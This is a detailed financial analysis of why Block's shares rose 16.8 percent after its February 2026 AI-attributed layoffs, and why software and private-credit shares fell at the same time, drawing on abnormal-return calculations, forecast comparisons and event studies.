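# The stock market reaction to Block's February 2026 layoffs attributed to AI

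## The announcement and how the shares moved

On 26 February 2026, the US payments company Block, Inc. announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave artificial intelligence as the reason. The next day the shares closed 16.8 percent higher, although the US market fell. Other large employers had announced layoffs in the preceding months, but Dorsey was unusually explicit about AI, and Block was cutting jobs while its profits grew. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* inferred that investors' approval gave other chief executives permission, and perhaps a motive, to consider similar cuts.

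Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, started the company with others in 2009 as Square, and it became Block in 2021. Two businesses, Square and Cash App, account for almost all of the company. Square sells payment processing, card readers, software and loans to shops, restaurants and other small firms. According to Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, more than 4.5 million sellers used Square in 2025 and took $250 billion in payments through it. Consumers use Cash App, a phone app, to send each other money, spend, borrow and buy bitcoin. In December 2025, 59 million accounts made at least one transaction on it. Block also owns most of the music service TIDAL and makes bitcoin-mining machines. At the end of 2025 it had 10,205 full-time employees, about a quarter of them outside the United States.

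### What Block announced

Block announced the layoffs in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, released with its fourth-quarter results after the stock market closed on a Thursday. Dorsey wrote that the company would go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, a reduction "by nearly half". Many headlines repeated that phrase, which rounds the figure up. The cut was a little over 41 percent of the 10,205 employees Block had in December, and the company put it at "over 40%" further on in the same letter.

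Block also filed a Form 8-K, the report that a US-listed company must make to the regulator when something material happens. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) estimated that the cuts would cost $450 million to $500 million, mainly in severance, notice pay and benefits, and would be almost complete by the end of June.

Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools", his term for AI, had changed what it takes to build and run a company. He said a much smaller team using the tools that Block was building "can do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving faster every week. He also wrote that 2025 had been a strong year. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reported that in a post on X the same day, he insisted that trouble at the company was not the reason for the cuts. He had seen two options, which were to cut gradually over months or years or to do it all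 at once. Block had already tried something like the gradual approach, with rolling job cuts and a restructuring that went back to 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Dorsey also granted that the company had over-hired during the pandemic, which is one reason to doubt that AI explains the whole cut.

In the letter, Dorsey also wrote, "I think most companies are late," and predicted that within a year the majority of companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes. That prediction can be checked when the year ends in late February 2027.

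The results in the letter include gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. Block prefers it to revenue as a gauge of its size because a Cash App customer's bitcoin purchase adds a large sum to revenue, but Block keeps only a small part of it. In the fourth quarter, bitcoin products brought in $1.98 billion of Block's $6.25 billion in revenue, nearly a third, but only $118 million of its $2.87 billion in gross profit, about 4 percent. Annual revenue hardly moved, from $24.12 billion in 2024 to $24.19 billion in 2025, because bitcoin revenue shrank. Gross profit rose 17 percent over the year, and in the fourth quarter it was 24 percent higher than a year before.

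Adjusted operating income is Block's measure of the profit from running the business. It counts shares given to staff as a cost but excludes certain items, including restructuring charges and write-downs on acquired businesses. In the fourth quarter it was $588 million, up 46 percent from a year earlier, compared with $485 million of operating income under standard accounting rules. The layoffs will raise adjusted operating income by reducing wages, but their cost of up to $500 million will not lower it because restructuring charges are excluded.

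Block also raised its published forecast of its 2026 results. Investors learned of the layoffs, a strong quarter and a better forecast within the same few minutes, so the share price alone doesn't show how they reacted to each.

### From $54.53 to $63.70

Block's shares gained 5 percent that Thursday and closed at $54.53, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*. This gain came before the announcement, so the reaction should be measured from the $54.53 close.

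After-hours trading followed in the evening, conducted electronically once the exchange had closed. US companies often publish results then, so the first response to earnings news tends to appear in after-hours prices. But few people trade at that time, so a modest number of orders can move a price a long way. The same is true of premarket trading, in the morning before the exchange opens.

The reported gain depended on when each journalist checked the price. Reuters reported a rise of 22 percent in an early version of its story, *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026), and 25 percent in a fuller version, *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut nearly half its workforce in AI overhaul* (2026). Kurtenbach gave an after-hours price of nearly $69, which works out to a gain of about 26 percent. Before the exchange opened on Friday, the gain was more than 20 percent, and around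 midday, when Angelo's article appeared, it was nearly 18 percent. The shares closed on 27 February at $63.70, up $9.17 or 16.8 percent, according to Briefing.com's market report, *Stocks finish week on lower note as software disruption intensifies* (2026).

The percentage gains in the low and mid-twenties that people often quote for Block's shares all come from after-hours or premarket trading. At $69 in after-hours trading, the shares had gained $14.47, but they lost $5.30 of that, a little over a third, by Friday's close. With roughly 599 million shares outstanding (the count in the *Form 10-K* for 20 February), the closing gain raised the company's value by about $5.5 billion, from $32.7 billion to $38.2 billion. At the after-hours price, the increase would have been about $8.7 billion.

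It is unclear why the gain shrank. Some investors may have had second thoughts after reading the letter and listening to the conference call, or a few eager buyers may have set an unreliable price that evening. Friday's falling market explains little of the change, since a drop in line with the index would have taken about 30 cents off a $69 share. Either way, the close is the better measure because it reflects trades involving far more money.

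The rise in Block's share price from $54.53 to $63.70 increased its earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by annual earnings per share. Block's adjusted earnings for 2025 were $2.37 a share, so investors went from paying 23 times those earnings to paying about 27 times. Investors accept a higher multiple when they expect later earnings to be larger or feel surer of them.

### Allowing for the rest of the market

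A share can rise simply because the market or its sector is rising. To remove that effect, economists calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return expected from the movement of the market or sector. In the simplest version, the expected return is an index's return on the same day.

On 27 February the S&P 500, the standard index of large US companies, fell 0.4 percent. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026) put this down to worries about AI, a bad inflation report and tension between the United States and Iran. Block's abnormal return against the index was therefore

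16.8 − (−0.4) = 17.2 percentage points.

An exchange-traded fund of software companies, the iShares fund that Briefing.com tracks, lost 1.3 percent. Against that fund the abnormal return was

16.8 − (−1.3) = 18.1 percentage points.

The second figure looks like the fairer comparison, since Block is closer to a software company than to the average member of the S&P 500. But software shares fell that day partly because Block's own announcement added to fears of AI competition. That would make the abnormal return look slightly too large, so 17.2 is the safer number to quote.

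A further refinement allows for Block's beta, the percentage by which its shares tend to move when the market moves by 1 percent. Google Finance listed a beta of 2.55 for Block in October 2026, which is high. With that beta, Block would have been expected to lose about 1 percent on the day, so the abnormal return becomes 17.8 points. This is only a rough check, because a beta published in October may draw on price movements from after the announcement, and perhaps on the jump itself. But all three methods give results within a point of each other, and under none of them does the general market explain the rise.

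Jumps as large as the one on 27 February are rare, but Block's shares had fallen just as sharply about a year earlier. On 21 February 2025, they dropped 17.7 percent in a day, from $83.04 to $68.35, according to Motley Fool's *Block (NYSE: XYZ) Share Price and News*. They also lost almost 9 percent on 12 February 2026, two weeks before the announcement, according to the daily prices that Stock Alarm lists.

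### The longer slide

Axios noted that Block's shares had lost more than 16 percent in the year before the announcement and 76 percent in five years. The gain of 27 February was modest by comparison. It did not quite recover even the past year's loss, because a share that has fallen 16 percent must rise 19 percent to return to its earlier price.

The table compares the closing price of $63.70 with earlier prices. Macrotrends' *Block* gives the record price and the year-end prices for 2022 and 2024, and TickerLeague's *What If You Invested $1,000 in Block (XYZ)?* gives the date of the 2023 low. The price at the end of 2025 is calculated from the year-to-date change that Barchart reported in late January.

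| Date | Closing price | $63.70 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2021 (record) | $281.81 | 77% lower |
| End of 2022 | $62.84 | 1% higher |
| 30 October 2023 (low) | $39.22 | 62% higher |
| End of 2024 | $84.99 | 25% lower |
| End of 2025 | about $65 | 2% lower |
| 12 February 2026 | $49.09 | 30% higher |

Nearly all of the five-year loss in Block's shares came from a single collapse between August 2021 and the end of 2022. After that, the shares moved between about $39 and $99 with no lasting gain or loss, and someone who bought at the end of 2022 was roughly even on the evening of 27 February 2026.

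It may be more useful to compare the jump with Block's recent share prices. The shares closed at $64.59 on 27 January, then fell by almost a quarter in little more than two weeks. They had recovered some of this loss by 26 February. The jump returned them to their level of a month earlier, which was still just below their price at the start of the year. Even the evening price of $69 was below the $72.22 they had touched on 7 January.

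Axios took the long decline as a sign that Dorsey was under pressure to change something, but noted that he denied the layoffs had to do with Block's financial performance. These could both be true, since Block's gross profit grew by 17 percent in 2025 while its shares lost about 23 percent of their value.

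## What the price was responding to

A share price moves when investors learn something they did not expect. Block's accounts and forecasts allow a rough estimate of what the fourth-quarter results, the extra growth forecast for 2026 and the lower costs were each worth to investors. The accounts do not list AI separately, so its effect has to be looked for in the part of the rise that those three do not explain.

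### A quarter close to expectations

The fourth-quarter results were good, but analysts had expected them to be. Adjusted earnings were 65 cents a share against a forecast of 64 cents, and revenue was $6.25 billion, slightly below the expected $6.29 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026). Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay was $930 million, against a forecast of $915 million, according to TIKR's *Block’s 40% Headcount Cut Unlocks 54% Profit Growth*.

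Gross profit was more of a surprise. In *Our Financial Outlook*, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja (2025), told investors in November to expect $10.24 billion for all of 2025. Given the results for the first three quarters, that implied $2.75 billion for the fourth. Block earned $2.87 billion, about $120 million more.

Only about 20 cents of each dollar of that $120 million became profit. The same subtraction for adjusted operating income gives a forecast of about $564 million for the quarter, and the result was $588 million. One reason is lending. Block counts loan losses as an operating expense, so its gross profit rises as soon as it lends more, before any borrower has failed to repay. Its losses on loans and payments rose from $245 million to $510 million in a year, an increase equal to nearly half of the growth in gross profit.

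A quarter like this can't explain much of a 16.8 percent rise by itself, but it may have made the forecast for 2026 easier to believe.

### The forecast in November and in February

Ahuja's November slides also included a preliminary forecast for 2026. The table shows it beside the forecast Block published in its February letter. 3.20 appears twice by coincidence, once in dollars per share and once in billions of dollars.

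| Forecast for 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion | +$0.22 billion (1.8%) |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion | +$0.50 billion (18.5%) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.20 | $3.66 | +$0.46 (14.4%) |

Most of the extra gross profit came from the strong end to 2025. Ahuja had forecast growth of 17 percent. Applying that rate to Block's actual 2025 gross profit gives $12.12 billion, so the higher 2025 base accounts for $0.14 billion of the $0.22 billion increase. The remaining $0.08 billion depends on faster growth in 2026.

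Earnings per share rose by a smaller percentage than operating income, partly because of interest costs. In prepared remarks for its conference call, Block forecast interest costs of about $200 million for 2026, modestly more than it had expected in the autumn, because it had put more money into share buybacks and Cash App loans.

### How much came from lower costs

Adjusted operating income can rise because gross profit rises or because costs fall. If every dollar of the extra gross profit became operating income, it would supply $0.22 billion of the $0.50 billion increase, and lower costs would have to supply the other $0.28 billion, or 56 percent. That share is a minimum, since no company turns all of its additional gross profit into operating income.

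Several figures suggest a more realistic share. In *Block Investor Day 2025 Transcriptions*, Ahuja (2025) said that Block was converting a third of its growth in 2025 into operating income and would reinvest some of any gross profit above the forecast. The November forecast implied that about 37 cents of each additional dollar of gross profit would become operating income in 2026, while the fourth quarter's surplus yielded about 20 cents. At rates between 20 and 37 cents, the extra gross profit adds only $0.04 billion to $0.08 billion to operating income, so lower costs have to supply $0.42 billion to $0.46 billion, or 84 to 91 percent of the increase.

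The February forecast as a whole supports the same conclusion. In it, operating income grows by 61 cents for each dollar of growth in gross profit, more than the roughly 50 cents Ahuja had set as a goal for 2028. She had already included some savings from automation in the November figures, so the change since then must come from something new. In her February remarks, she attributed it to a "smaller cost structure" combined with planned investments.

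The $0.42 billion to $0.46 billion is what remains of the savings after Block pays for those investments. It also covers only part of a year. Ahuja expected a modest benefit in the first quarter, more in the second and the full effect in the second half. The saving should therefore be larger in 2027 than in 2026, if it lasts.

### The charge that the forecast omits

Block expected to record most of the $450 million to $500 million charge for the layoffs in the first quarter, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Most of the charge is cash, but some is the accounting cost of shares that employees receive as they leave. Adjusted operating income and adjusted earnings per share both exclude restructuring charges, so neither of the February forecasts includes it.

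If Block deducted the charge, its forecast of operating income would fall from $3.20 billion to between $2.70 billion and $2.75 billion, almost exactly where it stood in November. Earnings per share would do slightly worse, falling from $3.66 to roughly $3.05 to $3.11. That assumes the tax rate in the mid-20s that Block expects and about 616 million shares, which put the charge at 55 to 61 cents a share. In 2026, then, the layoffs cost shareholders about as much as they bring in, so an investor who paid more for the shares on 27 February was paying for earnings in 2027 and later.

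Leaving the charge out is defensible because severance is paid once and wages are saved every year. Anyone valuing the company should therefore subtract the charge once and not treat it as a permanent drop in earnings. After tax it is about $0.36 billion, which is small beside the $5.5 billion gain in Block's market value. But Block also excluded $302 million of "contingencies, restructuring and other charges" in 2024 and $169 million in 2025. Some of that was for legal and other matters, but an investor who ignores such items every year will overestimate what the company earns.

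### Price and forecast earnings

Measured against Block's earnings for 2025, the earnings multiple rose from 23 to 27. That makes it look as though investors had become much more enthusiastic. But the 2025 figure was fixed, so any rise in the price had to appear as a higher multiple. The forecast for 2026 changed at the same time as the price, and against that forecast the multiple hardly moved:

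- before the announcement, $54.53 ÷ $3.20 = 17.0
- at the close on 27 February, $63.70 ÷ $3.66 = 17.4

Forecast earnings rose 14.4 percent and the share price rose 16.8 percent. If investors had kept paying 17.0 times forecast earnings, the extra 46 cents per share would have added $7.84 to the price. The shares gained $9.17, so the remaining $1.33, about 15 percent of the gain, reflects all other factors, including any premium for Block's good use of AI.

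Lower costs account for 56 to 91 percent of the increase in operating income. If the $7.84 is divided in the same proportions, they account for $4.40 to $7.10 of the rise in the share price, probably closer to $7.10. This method is rough because it treats a dollar of savings and a dollar from growth as equally valuable, but it suggests that the saving on staff was the largest single part of what investors paid for.

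One objection is that investors do not have to believe a company's forecast. If they had expected much more than $3.20 a share before the announcement, $3.66 would have been a smaller surprise, and more of the gain would be unexplained. Analysts' consensus, the average of their published estimates, is a reasonable check. *Block Stock Skyrockets as Jack Dorsey Announces Layoffs for Half the Company* (Raghunath, 2026), an article on the site of a company that sells investment data, put it at $3.22. Using that figure, the multiple rose from 16.9 to 17.4, and the unexplained part of the gain is about 3 percent instead of about 2 percent.

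The result depends on using the closing price. At $69 in after-hours trading on Thursday, investors were paying 18.9 times the new forecast, about 11 percent more than before. That premium may have been for AI or for something else, and most of it had gone by Friday's close.

Block's shares had jumped on a forecast before, rising 9 percent in November when Ahuja presented the three-year outlook, as TSG's *Block’s Stock Pops 9% on Gross Profit Forecast, 3-year Financial Outlook* (2025) reported. There were no mass layoffs that day, but Block also announced $5 billion of additional share buybacks, which probably helped.

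### What analysts did with the news

Morgan Stanley made the most prominent change, moving Block from "equal-weight" to "overweight", which amounts to advice to buy, and raising its share price target from $72 to $93. According to iTiger's *Block's Product Improvements are Driving Faster Growth, TAM Expansion, Morgan Stanley Says*, the bank's analysts put better products and a larger potential market first among their reasons. They also expected the layoffs to save $1 billion a year, and thought that higher gross profit per employee could justify a higher valuation. They called the cuts a "big risk" that could derail Block's plans, but judged the company better placed than before to absorb the disruption.

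The market-news sites Circlo and Parameter both published the new earnings estimates from Morgan Stanley analyst James Faucette. The table recalculates the multiple with the new estimates and with the earlier figures, using the closing prices of $54.53 and $63.70 for each.

| Earnings per share used | Before | After | Multiple before | Multiple after | Change in multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
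| Block's forecast for 2026 | $3.20 | $3.66 | 17.0 | 17.4 | +2% |
| Consensus for 2026, then Block's forecast | $3.22 | $3.66 | 16.9 | 17.4 | +3% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | $3.19 | $3.81 | 17.1 | 16.7 | −2% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2027 | $4.10 | $5.19 | 13.3 | 12.3 | −8% |

The shares became cheaper relative to Morgan Stanley's estimates of future earnings. The 2027 estimates are more informative because they include a full year of savings. They are also one bank's opinion, which was unusually favourable at the time, so they do not prove that investors paid too little. But they make it harder to argue that the price included a large premium for AI.

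Faucette's new target of $93 is 18 times his earnings estimate for 2027, according to Circlo. His old target of $72 was 17.6 times his old estimate. Nearly all of the increase in the target therefore came from higher estimated earnings, and most of those added earnings seem to come from the layoffs. A saving of $1 billion a year is worth about $1.22 a share after tax, which is more than the $1.09 he added to his 2027 estimate. Unless he expected Block to reinvest much of the saving, better products contributed less to his estimate than his explanation suggests.

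Investors did not price in the full value of a permanent $1 billion annual saving. After tax, the saving would leave about $0.75 billion a year, which would have added $12.8 billion to Block's market value at 17 times earnings, or $7.5 billion at a cautious 10 times. The actual gain was $5.5 billion, and part of that was for expected growth. Investors may have expected Block to spend some of the saving, feared that the cuts would do damage, or already counted on some cost-cutting before the announcement.

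Bank of America also raised its target, to $86, according to MEXC's *Morgan Stanley and BofA Boost Block (XYZ) Price Targets Following Major Restructuring* (2026), and TD Cowen raised its target to $95. Truist didn't upgrade the shares until 18 March, and its target was only $77. Truist's reason, according to TIKR, was that the smaller workforce could lift profit margins further than most analysts expected. None of these targets is strong evidence of a change of mind about AI, because analysts' targets were already far above the share price. Raghunath listed an analysts' target of $84 when the shares stood at $55.

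### Market value per job

Block's market value rose by $5.49 billion, based on the share count in its annual report. Cutting the workforce from 10,205 to 6,000 removes about 4,200 jobs, so the gain was about $1.3 million per job cut, though that ratio may be misleading.

The division is correct but overstates what each job cut was worth, because some of the $5.49 billion reflected growth and the strong fourth quarter. The part that the earlier split assigns to lower costs is between $0.6 million and $1 million per job, and that covers many years of savings. Morgan Stanley's figure of $1 billion a year in savings is roughly $240,000 per job before tax, and Block has to spend about $110,000 per job on severance and related costs to get it.

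The figure also depends on which prices are used. It is $2.1 million at the after-hours price of $69, but slightly below zero when measured from the close of 27 January, a month before, because the shares were higher then. It is also an average, so it is no reason to think that Block could have gained another $1.3 million by cutting one more job. At some point, Block would begin to lose customers if it kept cutting.

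### What the calculation takes for granted

The stable multiple shows that investors added little to the price beyond what the new forecast justified, but not why they believed the forecast. The claim about AI could have been a large part of the reason.

Block was forecasting more gross profit than it had in November, with about 41 percent fewer employees. Fortune (2026) reported Ahuja as saying that gross profit per employee had risen from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that last doubling comes from having fewer employees. It would be an achievement only if the remaining 6,000 could keep the products running, sell them and build new ones.

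If gross profit came in 4 percent below the forecast and costs did not change, the shortfall of about $0.49 billion would erase almost all of the $0.50 billion increase in adjusted operating income. Some costs, such as loan losses, would probably fall too, so gross profit could fall slightly further short before the gain disappeared. Still, a few months of delayed products or unreliable payments could plausibly reduce gross profit by 4 percent.

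Investors also had to believe that the savings would last. An extra 46 cents of earnings per share is worth $7.84 only if something like it recurs every year and grows with the rest of the business, and it is worth just 46 cents if it comes in 2026 alone. If Block had to rehire many of the people it laid off, or pay contractors to do their work, most of that value would disappear.

Dorsey's explanation answers both worries, since AI tools that already do the work would keep doing it. But the evidence Block offered that evening was too weak to support its forecast. Ahuja said that the amount of finished code per engineer had risen by more than 40 percent since September. Taken at face value, a 40 percent rise would let 71 percent of the engineers produce as much code as before. That would justify cutting 29 percent of engineers, but it isn't evidence for cutting other staff. She also said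 that some of the automation was at an early stage and that the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale". In May, Block (2026) told shareholders that it had beaten its first-quarter forecast and was raising its outlook for the year, but investors buying the shares in February could not have known that.

An investor could also believe the forecast without believing the AI explanation. Dorsey had admitted that Block over-hired during the pandemic, and an investor who thought thousands of its employees had never been needed would also expect 6,000 people to be enough and the savings to last. That investor and one who believed the AI explanation could have agreed on $3.66 a share and a price of $63.70, so we can't tell from the price which of them was buying.

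## Why other software shares fell

Block's shares rose on 27 February, but those of many other software companies fell. According to Briefing.com's *Stocks finish week on lower note as software disruption intensifies*, the S&P 500's technology sector fell 2.2 percent, more than any other sector. The iShares software fund fell 1.3 percent. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, lost 2.3 percent, the Associated Press reported. Investment firms that lend to software companies or own them fell much further, with Apollo Global Management losing 8.6 percent and Blue Owl Capital 6 percent.

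AI can lower a company's staff costs, but it can also give the company's customers a cheaper substitute for what it sells. A hypothetical company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $80 million makes a profit of $20 million. If AI cuts its costs by 10 percent, profit rises to $28 million. If competition from a cheap AI product forces it to lower its prices by 10 percent while its costs and sales volume stay the same, profit falls to $10 million. If both happen, profit is $18 million, slightly less than before. Whether AI helps a given company therefore depends on which effect is larger, and fairly small changes in the estimate of either effect change expected profit a lot.

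### How AI could reduce a software company's earnings

Most large business software companies rent out their programs over the internet for a regular fee, an arrangement called software as a service. Investors worried that AI could reduce those fees in several ways.

Customers might build their own tools. Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, make this much cheaper than it used to be. Even without building anything, a customer might get a discount at renewal by making a believable threat to leave. In February there was little sign of customers leaving. Paul Wick of Seligman Investments told Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, that he saw no real evidence of corporations dropping large vendors for in-house alternatives. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, thought many customers would not risk their data by moving it.

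Customers might also need fewer licences. Many vendors charge per seat, or for each employee who uses the program, so a customer's layoffs reduce the vendor's revenue even if the customer is happy with the software. Wick said that job cuts at large corporations were already slowing the vendors' growth. Block's news is most relevant to this concern, because a vendor that had sold Block a seat for every employee would lose about 41 percent of those seats, and Dorsey expected most companies to follow.

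New competitors also threaten software companies. In January the AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and followed it with plug-ins for particular industries. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had billed the plug-ins as a relatively minor update, but they unsettled investors in legal services, financial data and real estate. Anthropic had built Cowork largely with its own coding tools, which suggested that other newcomers could build products quickly too.

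Any of these would squeeze profit margins, because a vendor that keeps its customers by cutting prices still has to pay its engineers and salespeople. Many vendors were also in poor shape to absorb the pressure, so some of the fall in their shares would make sense even without AI. Struta noted that their growth ran at about 30 percent a year during the pandemic, then fell and never recovered, and that their quarterly stock compensation had more than doubled since 2019.

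### Why lenders fell too

Software companies have borrowed heavily from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, reports in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) that these funds' loans to software-as-a-service companies rose from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19 percent of the funds' direct loans.

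A lender can lose more from AI than it can gain. If a borrower uses AI well, the lender still gets back only the loan and the interest, but if AI ruins the borrower, the lender may lose most of the money. Software borrowers are also riskier than most because they have more debt and depend more on future growth than borrowers in other industries, according to MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026).

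A borrower can have trouble refinancing well before its revenue falls. In an April podcast, Citi (2026) explained that a company whose loan comes due in 2028 will need a lender to extend it for another three to seven years. That lender has to judge what the company will look like in the 2030s, and may refuse even if business is fine at the time. Citi expected the default rate to rise from the mid-4 percent range to 7 percent.

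Share prices partly support this account. Business development companies are US funds that lend to smaller businesses, and many are publicly traded. Their shares fell by about 10 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, while software shares fell by almost 30 percent, according to BIS figures reported by ABF Journal. Shares of the lenders with more software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than shares of those with fewer. But *AI disruption in private credit*, a BIS bulletin from July 2026, found that uncertainty about AI had not yet affected the loans, and that shareholders had not valued lenders differently based on their software exposure. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 5-point gap, which may have closed after February or come from other differences between the lenders.

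Apollo and Blue Owl also earn fees for managing clients' money, so they lose income when clients withdraw it, even if every borrower repays. Worries about software helped drive record withdrawals from private credit funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Private Credit Funds Understating Their Exposure to Software Struggles* (2026), which summarised an analysis by The Wall Street Journal.

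### A sell-off already under way

Software shares had been falling for months before Block's announcement. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that software-as-a-service shares were down 15 percent for the year by 18 January. On 5 February the S&P 500 software and services index lost 4.6 percent in its seventh straight daily fall, with ServiceNow down 7.6 percent and Salesforce almost 5 percent. CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) attributed the fall partly to fear of AI competition. It also cited investors' doubts that heavy spending on AI would pay off, as Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend as much as $185 billion in 2026, mostly on AI.

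According to Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, Bank of America's Vivek Arya pointed out that investors were selling shares in the builders of AI because they expected poor returns, and shares in software companies because they expected AI to succeed. Both worries could be right, though they seem to contradict each other. If several companies sell equally capable AI, competition may keep its price so low that the builders earn little, and the low price would make AI more dangerous to software vendors.

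On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent. AppLovin, which sells advertising software to app developers, fell 19.7 percent even though its profit had beaten analysts' expectations, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Equinix, which runs data centres, rose 10.4 percent that day despite disappointing results, because its forecasts for 2026 were better than expected. Investors that month evidently cared less about last quarter's profit than about whether a company would gain or lose from AI in future. Cisco's 12.3 percent fall that day is weaker evidence of this because the company had warned of lower profit margins, and analysts suspected that expensive memory chips were the cause.

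On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as if in June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies replace white-collar staff with AI and at first earn record profits. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut more staff, and the cycle continues. By 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Lichtenberg's *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026) adds that, in the scenario, indebted software companies default on private loans because their clients use coding agents to avoid expensive contracts, and AI agents shopping for consumers avoid the 2 to 3 percent fees on card payments.

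On the Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that IBM's shares fell nearly 13 percent, those of the private equity firm KKR 9 percent, and those of the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the week's dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

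*The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports economists' objections to the essay. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, pointed out that demand for software engineers was up 11 percent from a year earlier, and argued that scarce energy and computing power would slow the spread of AI. Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America compared the selling to a bank run set off by a false rumour, in which people sell because they expect others to. If Irigoyen was right, the falls are evidence of how nervous investors were, but not much evidence of what AI will do to software companies.

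Dorsey's letter came four days after the essay and looked like the first step of its scenario. The scenario is also consistent with the rise in Block's shares, because a company that cuts staff keeps all the savings, while the loss of its former employees' spending is shared by every business they used to buy from.

### Did Block's news cause the falls of 27 February?

Briefing.com reported that trading opened with AI disruption "at the forefront" because of Block, and that the news weighed heavily on asset managers with money in software. But there was plenty of other bad news:

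- US wholesale prices had risen 2.9 percent in a year, against the 1.6 percent that economists expected, which made early cuts in interest rates less likely.
- Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell for a second day, and Briefing.com linked the fall to its announcement of a $30 billion investment in OpenAI.
- Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, had collapsed.
- Oil rose 2.8 percent because of tension between the United States and Iran.

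These would not all affect the same shares, so it helps to look at who fell.

| | Change on 27 February | Likely cause other than Block |
|---|---|---|
| Technology sector | −2.2% | Nvidia's weight in the sector |
| Software fund | −1.3% | The falling market |
| Salesforce | −2.3% | A 4% rise the day before |
| Apollo | −8.6% | The British lender's collapse |
| Blue Owl | −6% | Older worries about its software loans |
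| Goldman Sachs | −7.4% | Inflation, and so fewer company takeovers |
| Nvidia | −4.2% | Its OpenAI investment |
| United Airlines | −8.7% | Dearer oil |

The technology sector's fall is poor evidence of a reaction to Block, because the software fund fell less than the sector did and Nvidia pulled the US market down more than any other company. Iran and oil explain the fall in airline shares but not in Salesforce. Inflation is a better explanation for Goldman Sachs's fall than for the market's fall as a whole, because bad inflation news usually raises the interest rate on government bonds, but the rate on ten-year US bonds fell that day from 4.02 to 3.96 percent.

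The software fund's abnormal return against the S&P 500 was −0.9 percentage points, and Salesforce's was −1.9. Even if Block's announcement caused all of that, it added little to the losses of the preceding weeks. Apollo, which lends to software companies, had a much larger abnormal return of −8.2 points, but the British collapse happened at the same time and frightened the same investors. Block's announcement probably lowered software shares a little and lenders' shares somewhat more, though how much more is unknown.

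Prices from Thursday evening would be a better test of whether Block's letter or the inflation report caused the fall, because the letter was already out and the report did not come out until Friday. If Salesforce and Apollo fell within minutes of the letter, the inflation report could not have been the reason.

### What studies of AI news have measured

A single day's prices are hard to interpret, so researchers use event studies, which average the abnormal returns of many companies around one kind of news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) studied announcements about AI agents that can modernise old code, such as the COBOL programs that banks still rely on. The sample had 31 companies: eight that sell maintenance and modernisation of such systems, including IBM and Accenture; sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use them; and seven large software and infrastructure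 companies for comparison.

Over three trading days centred on 24 February, the eight sellers lost 6.39 percent relative to the comparison group, and the users lost 2.61 percent. That fits the idea that AI hurts companies that sell a service more than those that buy it. But when Gong leaves out the first day, the sellers' loss shrinks to 0.92 percent and the users gain 0.26 percent. Nearly all the losses came on 23 February, when investors were reacting to both the Citrini essay and news about old code, and the study cannot separate the two effects. It also cannot measure how far ordinary software companies fell, because Salesforce, ServiceNow and Adobe are in the comparison group, whose abnormal return is zero by construction. Gong reasonably calls the study exploratory, since it covers only 31 companies and a few dates.

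*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates how closely each US share moved with weekly growth in AI use, after allowing for movements in the overall market. It measures AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. The paper then compares the fifth of shares that moved most positively with this growth and the fifth that moved least positively, around 29 model releases by five leading developers. From the release day to five trading days later, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7 percent. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size, the difference was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

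So new AI models seem to separate winners from losers, though by much less than the falls of February 2026 would suggest. The winners are also hard to pick by industry. The average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero, and the S&P 500 company with the most positive exposure was AppLovin, which had lost a fifth of its value in one day on fears about AI. A two-year average is a poor predictor of how a share will behave in a panic. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than most. The method cannot distinguish shares that rose because AI would cut the company's costs from those that rose because it would help sell the company's products.

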